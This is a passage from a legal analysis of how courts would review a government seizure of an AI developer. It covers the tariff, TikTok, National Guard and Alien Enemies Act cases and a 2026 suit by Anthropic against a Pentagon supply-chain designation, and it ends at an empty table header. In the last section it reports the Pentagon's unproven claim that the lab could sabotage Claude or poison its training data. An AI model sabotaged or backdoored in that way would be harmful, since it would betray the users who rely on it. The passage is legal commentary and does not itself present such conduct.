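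That part of the opinion applied the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to grant so large a power in clear words, not just in text that could be read that way. The Court had already used the doctrine to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt because they are meant to give presidents flexibility. Roberts disagreed, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." The first emergency declared under the Act, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

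Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts on this point. Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to defeat the tariffs, while the three dissenters thought the doctrine did not bar them. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous." That may matter less to an AI company than it seems because, as Gorsuch pointed out, Kagan also relied on the extraordinary size of the power, its lack of precedent and common sense about what Congress delegates. If officials used an old statute to take over an AI developer for the first time, the novelty would count against them with all six justices in the majority.

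The ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, even though the only question was what the statute meant. The Regulatory Review reports that the government had collected more than $200 billion by then.

### Whether security laws deserve a broader reading

Donohue observes that courts have become less willing to defer on national security, and she thinks *Loper Bright* fits that trend. She also warns against overstating the decision's immediate effect, since few cases in this field had involved Chevron. *Learning Resources* supports her observation about deference where the meaning of a statute is at issue, because six justices rejected a president's reading of an emergency law even though he said the country's security and prosperity depended on it.

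Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that Congress deliberately uses broad language in foreign affairs and national security because it cannot foresee every threat and wants the President to be able to respond. He concluded that courts should read such statutes as written, without demanding extra clarity for major actions. He cited *Egan* and *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 decision that accepted much looser delegations in foreign affairs than in domestic matters. He also relied on the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who argued in 2024 that the major questions doctrine should carry less weight in foreign affairs. The Court had gone further in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), writing that matters of foreign policy and national security are "rarely proper subjects for judicial intervention."

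Kavanaugh interpreted the Act for himself, without trying to bring back Chevron, and would enforce a narrow security statute as strictly as any other. The disagreement is about how to handle broad wording, and for an AI lab it would mostly be about whether the seizure counted as a foreign or a domestic matter. Officials would emphasize foreign spies and competition with China. The company would say that the government had taken an American business because of what its product could do. It could also cite a footnote by Jackson in the steel case, which Kavanaugh relied on. That footnote separates "internal and external affairs" and allows looser delegations only for external affairs.

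Roberts left the government an argument. He stressed that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, and he declined to say how the major questions doctrine would apply to other powers that affect foreign relations. Presidents also have some constitutional authority of their own over national security. The company would reply that, since *Youngstown*, this authority has not included taking over a domestic business to keep up production.

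Donohue's trend is also weaker where judges have to assess a danger. The Supreme Court deferred to the government's predictions of a foreign threat when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, and in *Learning Resources* it did not examine the threat.

A passage about an older trade law may be the most useful part of the tariff ruling for a government choosing among existing statutes. In 1976 the Court allowed a president to charge fees on imported oil under a statute that let him take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. Roberts distinguished that case partly because the emergency powers act contains no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language." The Defense Production Act's allocation clause contains such language, so officials would argue that it leaves the conditions to the President. But a judge would still decide independently whether "allocate" can mean taking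 over a company's management and keeping its model locked away.

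## TikTok: predictions of harm on a compressed timetable

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok on security grounds, and within nine months two courts had upheld it. TikTok, a short-video app, had about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its parent, ByteDance, has large operations in China, and officials feared that the Chinese government would use the app to spy on Americans or manipulate what they watched. A forced sale is milder than a seizure because the government never runs the business. But TikTok claimed that the law violated its freedom of speech, so the courts had to examine the danger, which the judges in *Ralls* could not review at all.

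The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act prohibits app stores and hosting companies from carrying an app that a "foreign adversary" controls. It names ByteDance and TikTok, and gave them 270 days before the ban took effect. TikTok could avoid the ban through a sale if the President determined that the sale would end Chinese control and prevent any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

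Congress acted after two administrations had failed to settle the matter. In August 2020 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, and two federal courts blocked the prohibition because the Act did not give him that power. After a CFIUS review, he also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. business. ByteDance sued, and the court paused that case in February 2021 so the Biden administration could negotiate.

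### What officials feared and what TikTok offered

Officials made two technical claims, which the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) describes. One was that China could demand TikTok's user data from ByteDance and use it to track federal employees or find material for blackmail. TikTok collects its users' browsing history, keystroke patterns and approximate location, as well as their phone contacts if they agree, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's security services.

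The other claim was about the recommendation algorithm, which scores and ranks videos for each user. The American version ran on Oracle's computers, but ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, still wrote its code. Officials predicted that ByteDance would comply if China asked it to promote or bury videos on a subject such as Taiwan, and that users would never know.

TikTok made its last offer in August 2022, after at least 14 meetings or calls with officials. A separate American subsidiary, whose senior managers would need government approval, would limit ByteDance's access to personal data. Oracle would inspect the source code and finish its first review within 180 days. The government could order TikTok to shut down in some circumstances, such as when it ran unreviewed code. An AI developer trying to avoid a seizure might offer a similar package of access controls, outside inspection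 and an emergency shutdown.

Officials rejected the offer because some data would still reach China and ByteDance would still develop the algorithm. They did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises, and they thought they could not check whether it did, partly because TikTok's software was so large and complex. They believed that even if Oracle verified every line of code, China could influence users through commercial features that a code review would not reveal. The shutdown power was of limited use because it covered only certain breaches, which somebody would first have to detect.

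### A dispute of judgment

Because Congress had made the decision about TikTok, the court was not limited to an administrative record, an advantage for TikTok that a seized lab might lack. Both sides filed sworn statements from experts and officials. TikTok argued that these statements conflicted and that the court needed further proceedings to resolve the conflict.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found no factual dispute that mattered. Both sides agreed that TikTok would anonymize some data and that Oracle would review the code, but they disagreed about whether somebody could get around the anonymization and whether Oracle's review would be good enough. Ginsburg called these disputes "of judgment, not of fact," and concluded that TikTok would lose even if the court resolved every supposed factual dispute in the company's favor.

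That reasoning would worry an AI company, because engineers can often test whether a safeguard works, yet Ginsburg never had to decide whose experts were right about TikTok's safeguards. Whether a safeguard is adequate is a matter of judgment, so a lab should try to turn such disagreements into factual questions it can measure, such as how often testers got past the safeguard.

Ginsburg assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free-speech cases, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and that no milder measure would work almost as well. He held that the law passed, but gave great weight to the government's own assessment of the milder measures. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Who are we to judge, ask judges upholding TikTok ban* argues that a truly strict analysis would have considered how easily China could buy the same data elsewhere.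 Ginsburg had a partial answer, since Congress had passed a law alongside the TikTok Act that bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. He also held that Congress could deal with its most pressing concern first.

The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It did report that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, and Ginsburg found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction. Former employees had disclosed that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access. This showed that ByteDance could get the data, but not that the Chinese government had obtained it.

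Ginsburg relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to get from this evidence to a prediction about the United States. In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for foreign terrorist groups as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful methods. The government predicted that even this help would end up assisting violence. The Court gave that prediction weight because national-security officials must often act on "informed judgment" without concrete evidence, and because judges are less able to gather facts and draw inferences in this field. The rule resembles the deference courts give to scientific forecasts, but an agency can invoke it without any scientific expertise.

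*Humanitarian Law Project* does not require judges to accept every prediction. The Court refused to defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment, and it pointed to evidence that supported the government's view. Ginsburg likewise described his ruling as "fact-bound" and cited years of investigation and negotiation. A prediction officials assembled in a week would have less support.

### Thirty days at the Supreme Court

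| Date | Event | Days until the ban |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | President Biden signs the Act | 270 |
| May 17 | The parties ask the D.C. Circuit to hurry | 247 |
| September 16 | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 125 |
| December 6 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Act | 44 |
| December 16 | TikTok and its users ask the Supreme Court for an injunction | 34 |
| December 18 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 32 |
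| January 10, 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 9 |
| January 17 | The Supreme Court upholds the Act | 2 |

The D.C. Circuit had almost seven months to consider the TikTok case. The Supreme Court ruled 30 days after taking it and a week after argument. The Court had also taken 30 days to decide the steel mills case in 1952. Trump, then president-elect, had asked the justices to delay the ban, but according to the Free Speech Center's *TikTok v. Garland*, they did not specifically mention his request.

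The Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) without dissent. In an unsigned opinion, the justices cautioned that they had very little time to consider a new technology and that their analysis should be read narrowly. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, wrote that he could not "profess the kind of certainty" he would have liked.

The Court upheld the law on the data claim alone. The government had no American example of China manipulating the algorithm, and the Court avoided that claim by concluding that Congress would have passed the law to protect data anyway. Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to rely on it, remarking that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion." The Court also applied a more lenient test than Ginsburg had. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law need not be the least restrictive option as long as it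 does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, so the justices had little reason to examine TikTok's proposed safeguards closely.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get the same information. The Supreme Court applied a rule from a 1994 cable television case, that courts "must accord substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress." The Court reasoned that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, the government could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that it might. China had spent years collecting large sets of data on Americans, and its laws let it demand more from ByteDance. The justices cited *Humanitarian Law Project* for the same point.

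Government lawyers defending the seizure of an AI lab would cite this passage to show that the government need not wait for an attack. How much the passage helped them would depend on the kind of harm they predicted. If they said that China was about to steal the weights, they could point to a known adversary with a record of similar thefts, much as they did with TikTok. If they said that an unknown amateur would use the model to make a biological weapon, they would have no such record, and the forecast would depend much more on the test results. The Court also emphasized TikTok's size and its exposure to a foreign adversary, and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry."

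### The classified filings

The government blacked out classified passages in the brief and evidence it gave TikTok and offered the D.C. Circuit the full versions in private. TikTok objected and, as an alternative, asked the court to suspend the law temporarily and appoint a special master, an outsider who could recommend procedures or findings of fact. The court accepted the secret filings but based its decision entirely on the public record and dismissed TikTok's requests as moot. The Supreme Court also set the classified evidence aside, in a one-sentence footnote, though the government had argued that this evidence further supported the law.

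Gorsuch was pleased that the Court declined to consider the classified evidence. He wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns," and, like Judge Henderson in *Ralls*, he quoted the 1959 decision on a party's right to see the evidence. He thought there might be a way to let a party answer classified evidence and suggested that Congress or the federal courts' rules committee consider it. Until then, he wrote, the Court had "no business considering the government's secret evidence here."

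Gorsuch wrote only for himself. The other justices gave no reason for ignoring the classified filings, so a later court could still consider such evidence. Secret information may also have affected the outcome indirectly. Before passing the Act, Congress held classified briefings and hearings that TikTok had no chance to answer, and the courts then deferred to the judgment lawmakers had formed.

Setting secret evidence aside was easy in this case because the public evidence was so extensive. It included detailed statements from intelligence and FBI officials, several drafts of the proposed agreement and TikTok's account of how its software worked. If the only public evidence for seizing an AI lab were a two-page determination, a judge who set the secret evidence aside would have almost nothing to review.

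### Why it mattered that Congress had decided

Ginsburg wrote that the court's deference was "redoubled" by the repeated actions of Congress and the President. The House had passed the measure by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate by 79 to 18. Presidents of both parties had called TikTok a threat. Ginsburg also rejected TikTok's complaint that Congress had never explained why the company's safeguards were inadequate, because Congress, unlike an agency, does not have to make findings.

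Trump acted against the same company over much the same fears in 2020, but he lost in court because no statute authorized his actions. Congress supplied that authority in 2024, and its vote also gave the courts a strong reason to accept the prediction of harm.

A seizure law for AI would probably divide the decision between Congress and a secretary. Congress would decide that models above some capability threshold are dangerous, and the secretary would decide whether a particular model had crossed it. Courts would defer to Congress's general judgment, but that deference would not clearly extend to the secretary's finding. Government lawyers could ask courts to give the finding the weight that *Humanitarian Law Project* gives to security judgments, and the company could also challenge it under the APA. The TikTok Act divides the decision similarly for other apps. The President must determine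 that the app is a significant threat, after giving public notice and sending Congress a report with a classified annex at least 30 days in advance. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule on that procedure because no president had used it.

Congress could instead name a particular lab in a statute, as it named TikTok. The lab might then invoke the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial. TikTok made this argument and lost. Ginsburg reasoned that the Act required "a sale, not a confiscation," and that TikTok could return to the American market whenever it completed one. He rejected TikTok's claim for compensation partly because the company could still sell its assets. Neither reason would apply to a lab whose weights the government had taken.

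### A year without enforcement

The Supreme Court ruled two days before the deadline, but nobody enforced the law. Biden had already said that he would not enforce it on his last day in office, according to The Daily Signal's *At least one branch of the federal government is not prepared*. TikTok briefly went offline and then returned, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's newsletter, *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Trump ordered the attorney general to delay enforcement for 75 days, claiming that the Act interfered with his constitutional duty over national security, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West*. Further extensions followed, although the Act allowed only one.

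The Department of Justice told Apple that the company had not violated the Act by continuing to serve TikTok, and irrevocably gave up any claims against it. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) called the legal theory behind such letters radical because it would let a president nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

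ByteDance completed the sale in January 2026, a year after the deadline. It kept 19.9 percent of the new joint venture, just below the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. Oracle, which TikTok had once proposed as its outside inspector, became one of three managing investors that together own 45 percent. In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. The following month, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that employees could use the app on those devices again.

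The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel, which described the company as independent and said it was retraining the algorithm on American users' data. In 2022, officials had refused to rely on promises they could not check. ByteDance's loss of its controlling stake may justify the different treatment. But Techdirt complained in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) that the security concerns "magically melted away" once Trump had arranged the sale.

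The delay is good evidence that neither president thought disaster would follow if TikTok stayed online after January 19, 2025, but it doesn't show that the prediction of harm was wrong. China could have collected data throughout that year without anyone noticing, and officials had said they could not monitor such collection. The delay also ended in a sale, as Congress had wanted, although the parties to a later lawsuit disagree about whether the sale met the Act's conditions.

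In hindsight, the Supreme Court could have taken several more months to decide the case without changing what happened to the app. The justices could not have counted on that, because the statute set the deadline. A judge considering a stay pending review of an AI seizure would often have more freedom to test a claim of urgency by asking when officials first learned of the danger, what they had done since, and what would happen if the lab kept its weights under guard for another two weeks.

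Investors in TikTok's competitors brought the later lawsuit in the D.C. Circuit in March 2026. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, filed by their lawyer (Ballou 2026), alleges that the extensions were illegal and that ByteDance still had a deep operational relationship with the American business. It also asks to add an anonymous former TikTok employee to the case. The government said it would seek dismissal. It also objected to the investors' plan to attach evidence to their motions, although both sides had done so in 2024. It argued that a challenge to "presidential determinations" might call for different procedures. If the court agrees, a president's finding that a sale has removed a danger could be harder to test than Congress's original judgment that the danger existed.

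## National Guard deployments, 2025: was the condition for emergency power met?

In 2025, Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago over the objections of the states' governors, and courts had to decide several times how far they could test a president's own findings. The Guard is a part-time military force that governors normally command. Unlike Truman in 1952, Trump relied on a statute, which lets the President take over Guard units under certain conditions. The states argued that none of those conditions existed. Under a law for seizing AI labs, a judge would likewise have to decide how closely to check an official's claim that the law's conditions had been met.

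In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the first appeals court ruling, the Ninth Circuit drew on two old Supreme Court decisions that support different conclusions.

### Martin and Sterling

During the War of 1812, a New York militiaman named Jacob Mott refused to report when President James Madison called out the militia. A court-martial fined him, and the state took his property to collect the money. Mott sued to get it back, arguing that Madison's order was invalid. The law allowed the President to call out the militia only if an enemy had invaded or was about to.

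In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether such an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President." Justice Joseph Story reasoned that delay could be fatal in an invasion and that an army cannot function if every soldier may question the facts behind an order. He added that when a statute gives someone a power to use "upon his own opinion of certain facts," that person is the only judge of those facts. If a president abused the power, voters and Congress would have to deal with it.

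*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) gave judges a larger role. Governor Ross Sterling of Texas had declared martial law in an oil field and used it to limit how much oil the owners could pump. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because no emergency justified the limits. The Court accepted that officials facing violence have a "range of honest judgment", but held that judges could decide whether Sterling had gone beyond it. The case resembles an AI seizure more than *Martin* does, since Sterling used a claimed emergency to control a private business. But he was a governor, and government lawyers would argue that a president deserves more latitude.

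### Los Angeles: a plausible reading of the facts

Under 10 U.S.C. § 12406, the President may call the Guard into federal service if a foreign nation invades or threatens to invade, if there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. Trump invoked the statute on June 7, 2025, after two days of protests against immigration raids in the Los Angeles area. He and the defense secretary eventually called up 4,000 troops. California sued, and on June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ordered the government to return the troops to the governor's control. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order a week later.

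The government's main argument was that no court could review Trump's decision. The panel disagreed because Congress had listed conditions, and nothing in the text made the President the only judge of whether they were met. The panel also rejected the argument that the dispute was a political question, because accepting it would let a president ignore limits Congress wrote into a statute. A lab could use both points against an official who claimed that nobody may review a finding about its model.

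The panel then had to decide how much deference Trump's finding deserved. The judges wrote that, based on the text alone, they might have reviewed the finding like other findings of fact on which an executive power depends. But they considered themselves bound by *Martin*, because Congress had repeated much of the old militia law's wording in the modern statute and they presumed that it had also accepted the Supreme Court's interpretation. California objected that *Martin* was about a foreign invasion, but the panel answered that the Supreme Court had applied the same rule in 1849 to an uprising in Rhode Island.

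But the panel, borrowing from *Sterling*, held that courts may at least check that the president's finding "reflects a colorable assessment of the facts and law" within a range of honest judgment. "Colorable" here means little more than plausible. The panel did not accept that a president could call up the Guard on no evidence, or for a reason that was obviously absurd or in bad faith.

The evidence from June 6 and 7 easily met that standard. Protesters had pinned down several federal officers while throwing chunks of concrete, and had used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a parking garage. A thrown object shattered an officer's wrist during a confrontation in Paramount that lasted more than seven hours. California's own filings mentioned Molotov cocktails. A stricter judge might have given more weight to the end of the first evening, when Los Angeles police arrived about an hour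 after federal officers called them and the crowd eventually obeyed an order to disperse.

Breyer and the panel also disagreed about the word "unable." Breyer thought the condition was not met just because protesters made enforcement harder or riskier. The panel thought he was demanding a nearly total breakdown, but it also rejected the government's view that any interference would be enough, since that would make the conditions about invasion and rebellion pointless. The panel found the "unable" condition probably met, so it did not decide whether there was a rebellion.

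The test applies to the President's assessment of the law as well as the facts, which is hard to reconcile with the independence judges now claim in interpreting statutes. In October, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, *Newsom v. Trump*. In an opinion published with that order, one judge complained that the panel had worked on an "aggressively expedited timeline" and had mostly deferred to the President's view of whether he was acting legally.

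Government lawyers defending a seizure would cite the Ninth Circuit's test, but that test depends on two centuries of militia law, and a new AI statute would have no such history. The panel's remark about the statutory text alone suggests that courts could give a finding under an AI statute ordinary review. Careless drafting by Congress could deprive a lab of that review. If the law allowed seizure whenever the President "is of the opinion" that a model is dangerous, the government would quote Story's rule that such wording makes the President the sole judge of the facts.

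### Portland and Chicago: doubting the official account

On September 27, 2025, Trump announced that he was sending 200 Guard members to Portland, mainly to protect an immigration building where people had been protesting. Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the deployment a week later. According to Michigan Public (2025), she called the protesters' conduct "inexcusable" but found it "nowhere near" serious enough that regular law enforcement couldn't handle it. When Trump sent California troops to Oregon instead, she barred him from using any state's Guard there. The government complained that she had "impermissibly second-guessed" the commander in chief's military judgments.

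Two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Trump on October 20, saying that Immergut had given his finding "no deference," according to The Week's *Appeals court clears Trump's Portland troop deployment*. Eight days later the full court threw out that decision and took over the appeal, according to the timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops*. Immergut meanwhile held a trial, and on November 7, less than six weeks after Trump's announcement, she permanently barred the deployment. In a 106-page ruling, she found that it violated both the statute and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

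The Ninth Circuit let the Oregon troops stay under federal command while the appeal was pending, but they could not deploy (Murguia, 2026). Trump called off the Portland effort on December 31. The Justice Department then asked to drop its appeal in little more than a sentence (Wilson, 2026), and the court dismissed it on February 17, 2026. Immergut's injunction therefore stands, but the full Ninth Circuit never decided whether she had deferred too little.

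The government also lost in Chicago. On October 4 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard, and Texas troops followed. A federal district judge issued an order blocking the deployment, and the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, unanimously kept that part of the order in force. Both courts also rejected the claim that the protests were a rebellion or the danger of one, according to GBH (2025).

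The Chicago judge did not trust the government's sworn statements, partly because two officials had described arrests without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict three of those arrested. The same officials had also filed similar statements in a case where another judge found that immigration officers had probably violated protesters' free-speech rights.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), thought these were poor reasons to disregard so much evidence. The judge had not found that the officials knew about the grand juries, and the other court had never called their statements false. Much of the violence was undisputed, including injuries to more than 30 federal officers by early October and the ramming of a Border Patrol vehicle by two cars on October 4. The state's witnesses said that local police could protect federal officers,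 but according to an internal Chicago police dispatch after the ramming, no units would respond. This last point is Alito's strongest, because police who are able to help may still refuse.

### Why a model is harder to check than a protest

Judges need no special training to weigh this kind of evidence. If an official says that a mob has overwhelmed a building, a judge can check the claim against police reports, arrest records, video and testimony from people who were there. Oregon and Illinois could also use evidence from police officers who did not work for the federal government.

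A judge cannot observe a model's danger in the way that unrest on a street can be observed. Evaluators have to choose the tasks, run the model and grade its answers, and judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would work takes a biologist. Two competent teams may also get different scores because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. A model may be capable of serious harm even if nobody has misused it yet, whereas a quiet street is good evidence that police are coping.

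The judge would therefore need help from people who can interpret the tests, most of whom would work for the government or the lab. An outside group that had tested the model before the dispute began could serve a role similar to that of the local police, if it still had its results and could discuss them. Without such a witness, a judge who suspected that officials were exaggerating would have much less evidence than Immergut did. Both sides could present evidence at her trial, but a lab suing a cabinet secretary under the APA would usually be limited to the administrative record.

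The Chicago judge's method would still be useful if an official had cited one alarming result and left out three reassuring ones. The lab would need to show that the official knew about the reassuring results, because Alito's objection about the grand juries would apply to those results too.

### The Supreme Court decides what "regular forces" means

The government asked the Supreme Court to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. The Court refused by a vote of 6 to 3 on December 23, which was 80 days after Trump called up the Illinois troops. It decided what the statute probably meant and did not rule on how bad the violence was.

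The lower courts had mostly asked whether federal civilian officers could execute the laws. The Supreme Court requested extra briefs from both sides on the term "regular forces" and concluded that it probably refers to the professional military. On that reading, the President must be unable to execute the laws with the Army and the other regular services. The majority reasoned that this condition makes sense only where those services could lawfully execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows it.

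Trump had not invoked any statute that makes an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars using soldiers to execute the laws. The government relied instead on a president's inherent power to use soldiers to protect federal staff and buildings. It had long maintained that the Act does not prohibit such protection because it does not count as executing the laws. The majority reasoned that if guarding a building is not executing the laws under that Act, it probably isn't under the statute used to call up the Guard.

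The majority expressly declined to address "the reviewability of findings made by the President," under this statute or any other. The decision therefore leaves *Martin* and the Ninth Circuit's deferential test in place. The Ninth Circuit's conclusion about Los Angeles is now harder to defend, because the panel considered whether protesters impeded federal officers but not what the Army could do.

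Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on the simpler ground that Trump did not appear to have made the finding the statute requires, which concerns the military rather than civilian officers. This argument would be useful to an AI company because a judge can compare the wording of a finding with that of a law without reading any test results. If the law required that a model enable an amateur to build a weapon, a finding that it "outperforms expert virologists" would not be enough. But officials can often fix such a mistake by signing a reworded finding, and Kavanaugh, citing *Egan*, thought the President would have "great discretion" in making the correct one.

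Alito objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument that Illinois had given up in the lower courts. Trump had stated that "the regular forces of the United States" were not sufficient, and Alito thought judges should presume he had reached that conclusion properly. Alito also argued that, under the majority's reading, a judge checking whether a president is unable to use the military would have to survey all the country's military needs, which no court is equipped to do. If he is right, the reading that defeated the government in Chicago could make the government's next finding almost impossible for courts to test.

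The dispute over troops in cities continued after the ruling. Trump could still invoke the Insurrection Act, an older law on using troops at home, or claim inherent authority to send the regular military, but Just Security argues that the majority's reasoning creates new obstacles to both. In January 2026, Trump said of Portland, "We're allowed to go back in."

### What counts as an invasion

The meaning of words has also been central to litigation over the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The Act lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" (quoted in the Constitutional Accountability Center's *W.M.M. v. Trump*). Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan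 gang members*. On March 14, 2025, Trump declared that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government.

The next day the government flew Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. A judge in Washington ordered a halt while planes were in the air, but they did not turn back. In April the Supreme Court held that detainees had to challenge their removal individually where they were being held, and that the government had to give them enough notice to do so. All nine justices agreed that some judicial review was available, as the law professor Stephen Vladeck notes, but none of them decided whether there was an invasion.

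A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, did decide the question in September 2025. It found 2 to 1 that there was "no invasion or predatory incursion," mainly because it read those words to require some kind of military action. American intelligence agencies had rejected Trump's account of the gang's ties to Venezuela's government, according to Vladeck, but the panel's reading of the statute meant it did not have to settle that dispute. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote in dissent that a president's declaration of an invasion is "conclusive," The Washington Times (2025) reported.

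The full Fifth Circuit threw out the panel's ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and on August 13, 2026, it dismissed the appeal without deciding what counts as an invasion. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained that the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, so the court could no longer do anything for them. Judge James Ho would have upheld Trump's declaration because he thinks judges must defer to a president on whether an invasion exists.

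Vladeck considers the outcome a practical defeat for the government, which has apparently removed nobody under the Act since the March 2025 flights. But there is no binding precedent that the declaration was unlawful, so this president or a later one could rely on the same theory. The district court may still let other detainees take over the case.

Officials who expected to lose a case over an AI seizure could try something similar by returning the computers and weights before the judge ruled. But a case becomes moot only when a court cannot grant "any effectual relief whatever." If the government had copied the weights, the lab could still ask for an order to delete the copies, and its lawyers would be wise to request this in their first filing.

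## Anthropic in California: a court tests the Pentagon's technical claims

Judges in the Guard cases could compare the official account with police reports and video. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had to check official claims about an AI model. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from defense contracts, saying the company might sabotage its model, Claude, while American forces were relying on it. Lin had no technical expert of her own, but on August 27 she struck down the exclusion and concluded that officials had no evidence for their main technical claim.

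Unlike a seizure, the exclusion left Anthropic with its weights, computers and management, and the company could go on developing Claude. A seizure would do far more damage, but the government would probably defend it in much the same way, by citing a short official finding about an AI system and asking the court to defer on national security.

### The dispute behind both Anthropic cases

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic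 could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made similar wording standard for all the department's AI contracts in a January 2026 memorandum, as Lawfare recounts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

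Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. In his post, Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke." About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance," directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, and announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Government lawyers later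 conceded that no statute let him impose the contractor ban.

The formal designation followed on March 3 under two statutes. Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and a second suit, over 41 U.S.C. § 4713, went directly to the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all the measures 17 days later and a final judgment in August. The government filed its whole administrative record publicly, so Lin did not have to deal with secret test results, which would complicate a seizure case.

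### What section 3252 requires

Congress passed section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The law lets the Secretary exclude a company from supplying sensitive military and intelligence systems if there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. This includes the risk that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function." A court therefore has to consider whether the supplier is able to tamper with the system, whether it might do so, and whether it counts as an adversary.

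The Secretary must consult procurement officials and then make the written findings on necessity and milder measures. He must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.

Congress did not require the advance notice and hearing that contractors normally get before a ban. Lin thought this was because the expected targets were foreign spies and terrorists, who mostly have no right to due process. In her view, the internal steps were meant to replace that protection, so skipping them was serious.

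### Four technical claims

The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Its author, Emil Michael, was the under secretary for research and engineering and had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin's March opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, quoted his warning that someone with privileged access could "subtly poison the training data." He made three other technical claims.

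| Michael's claim | Anthropic's evidence | The government's answer by the summer |
|---|---|---|
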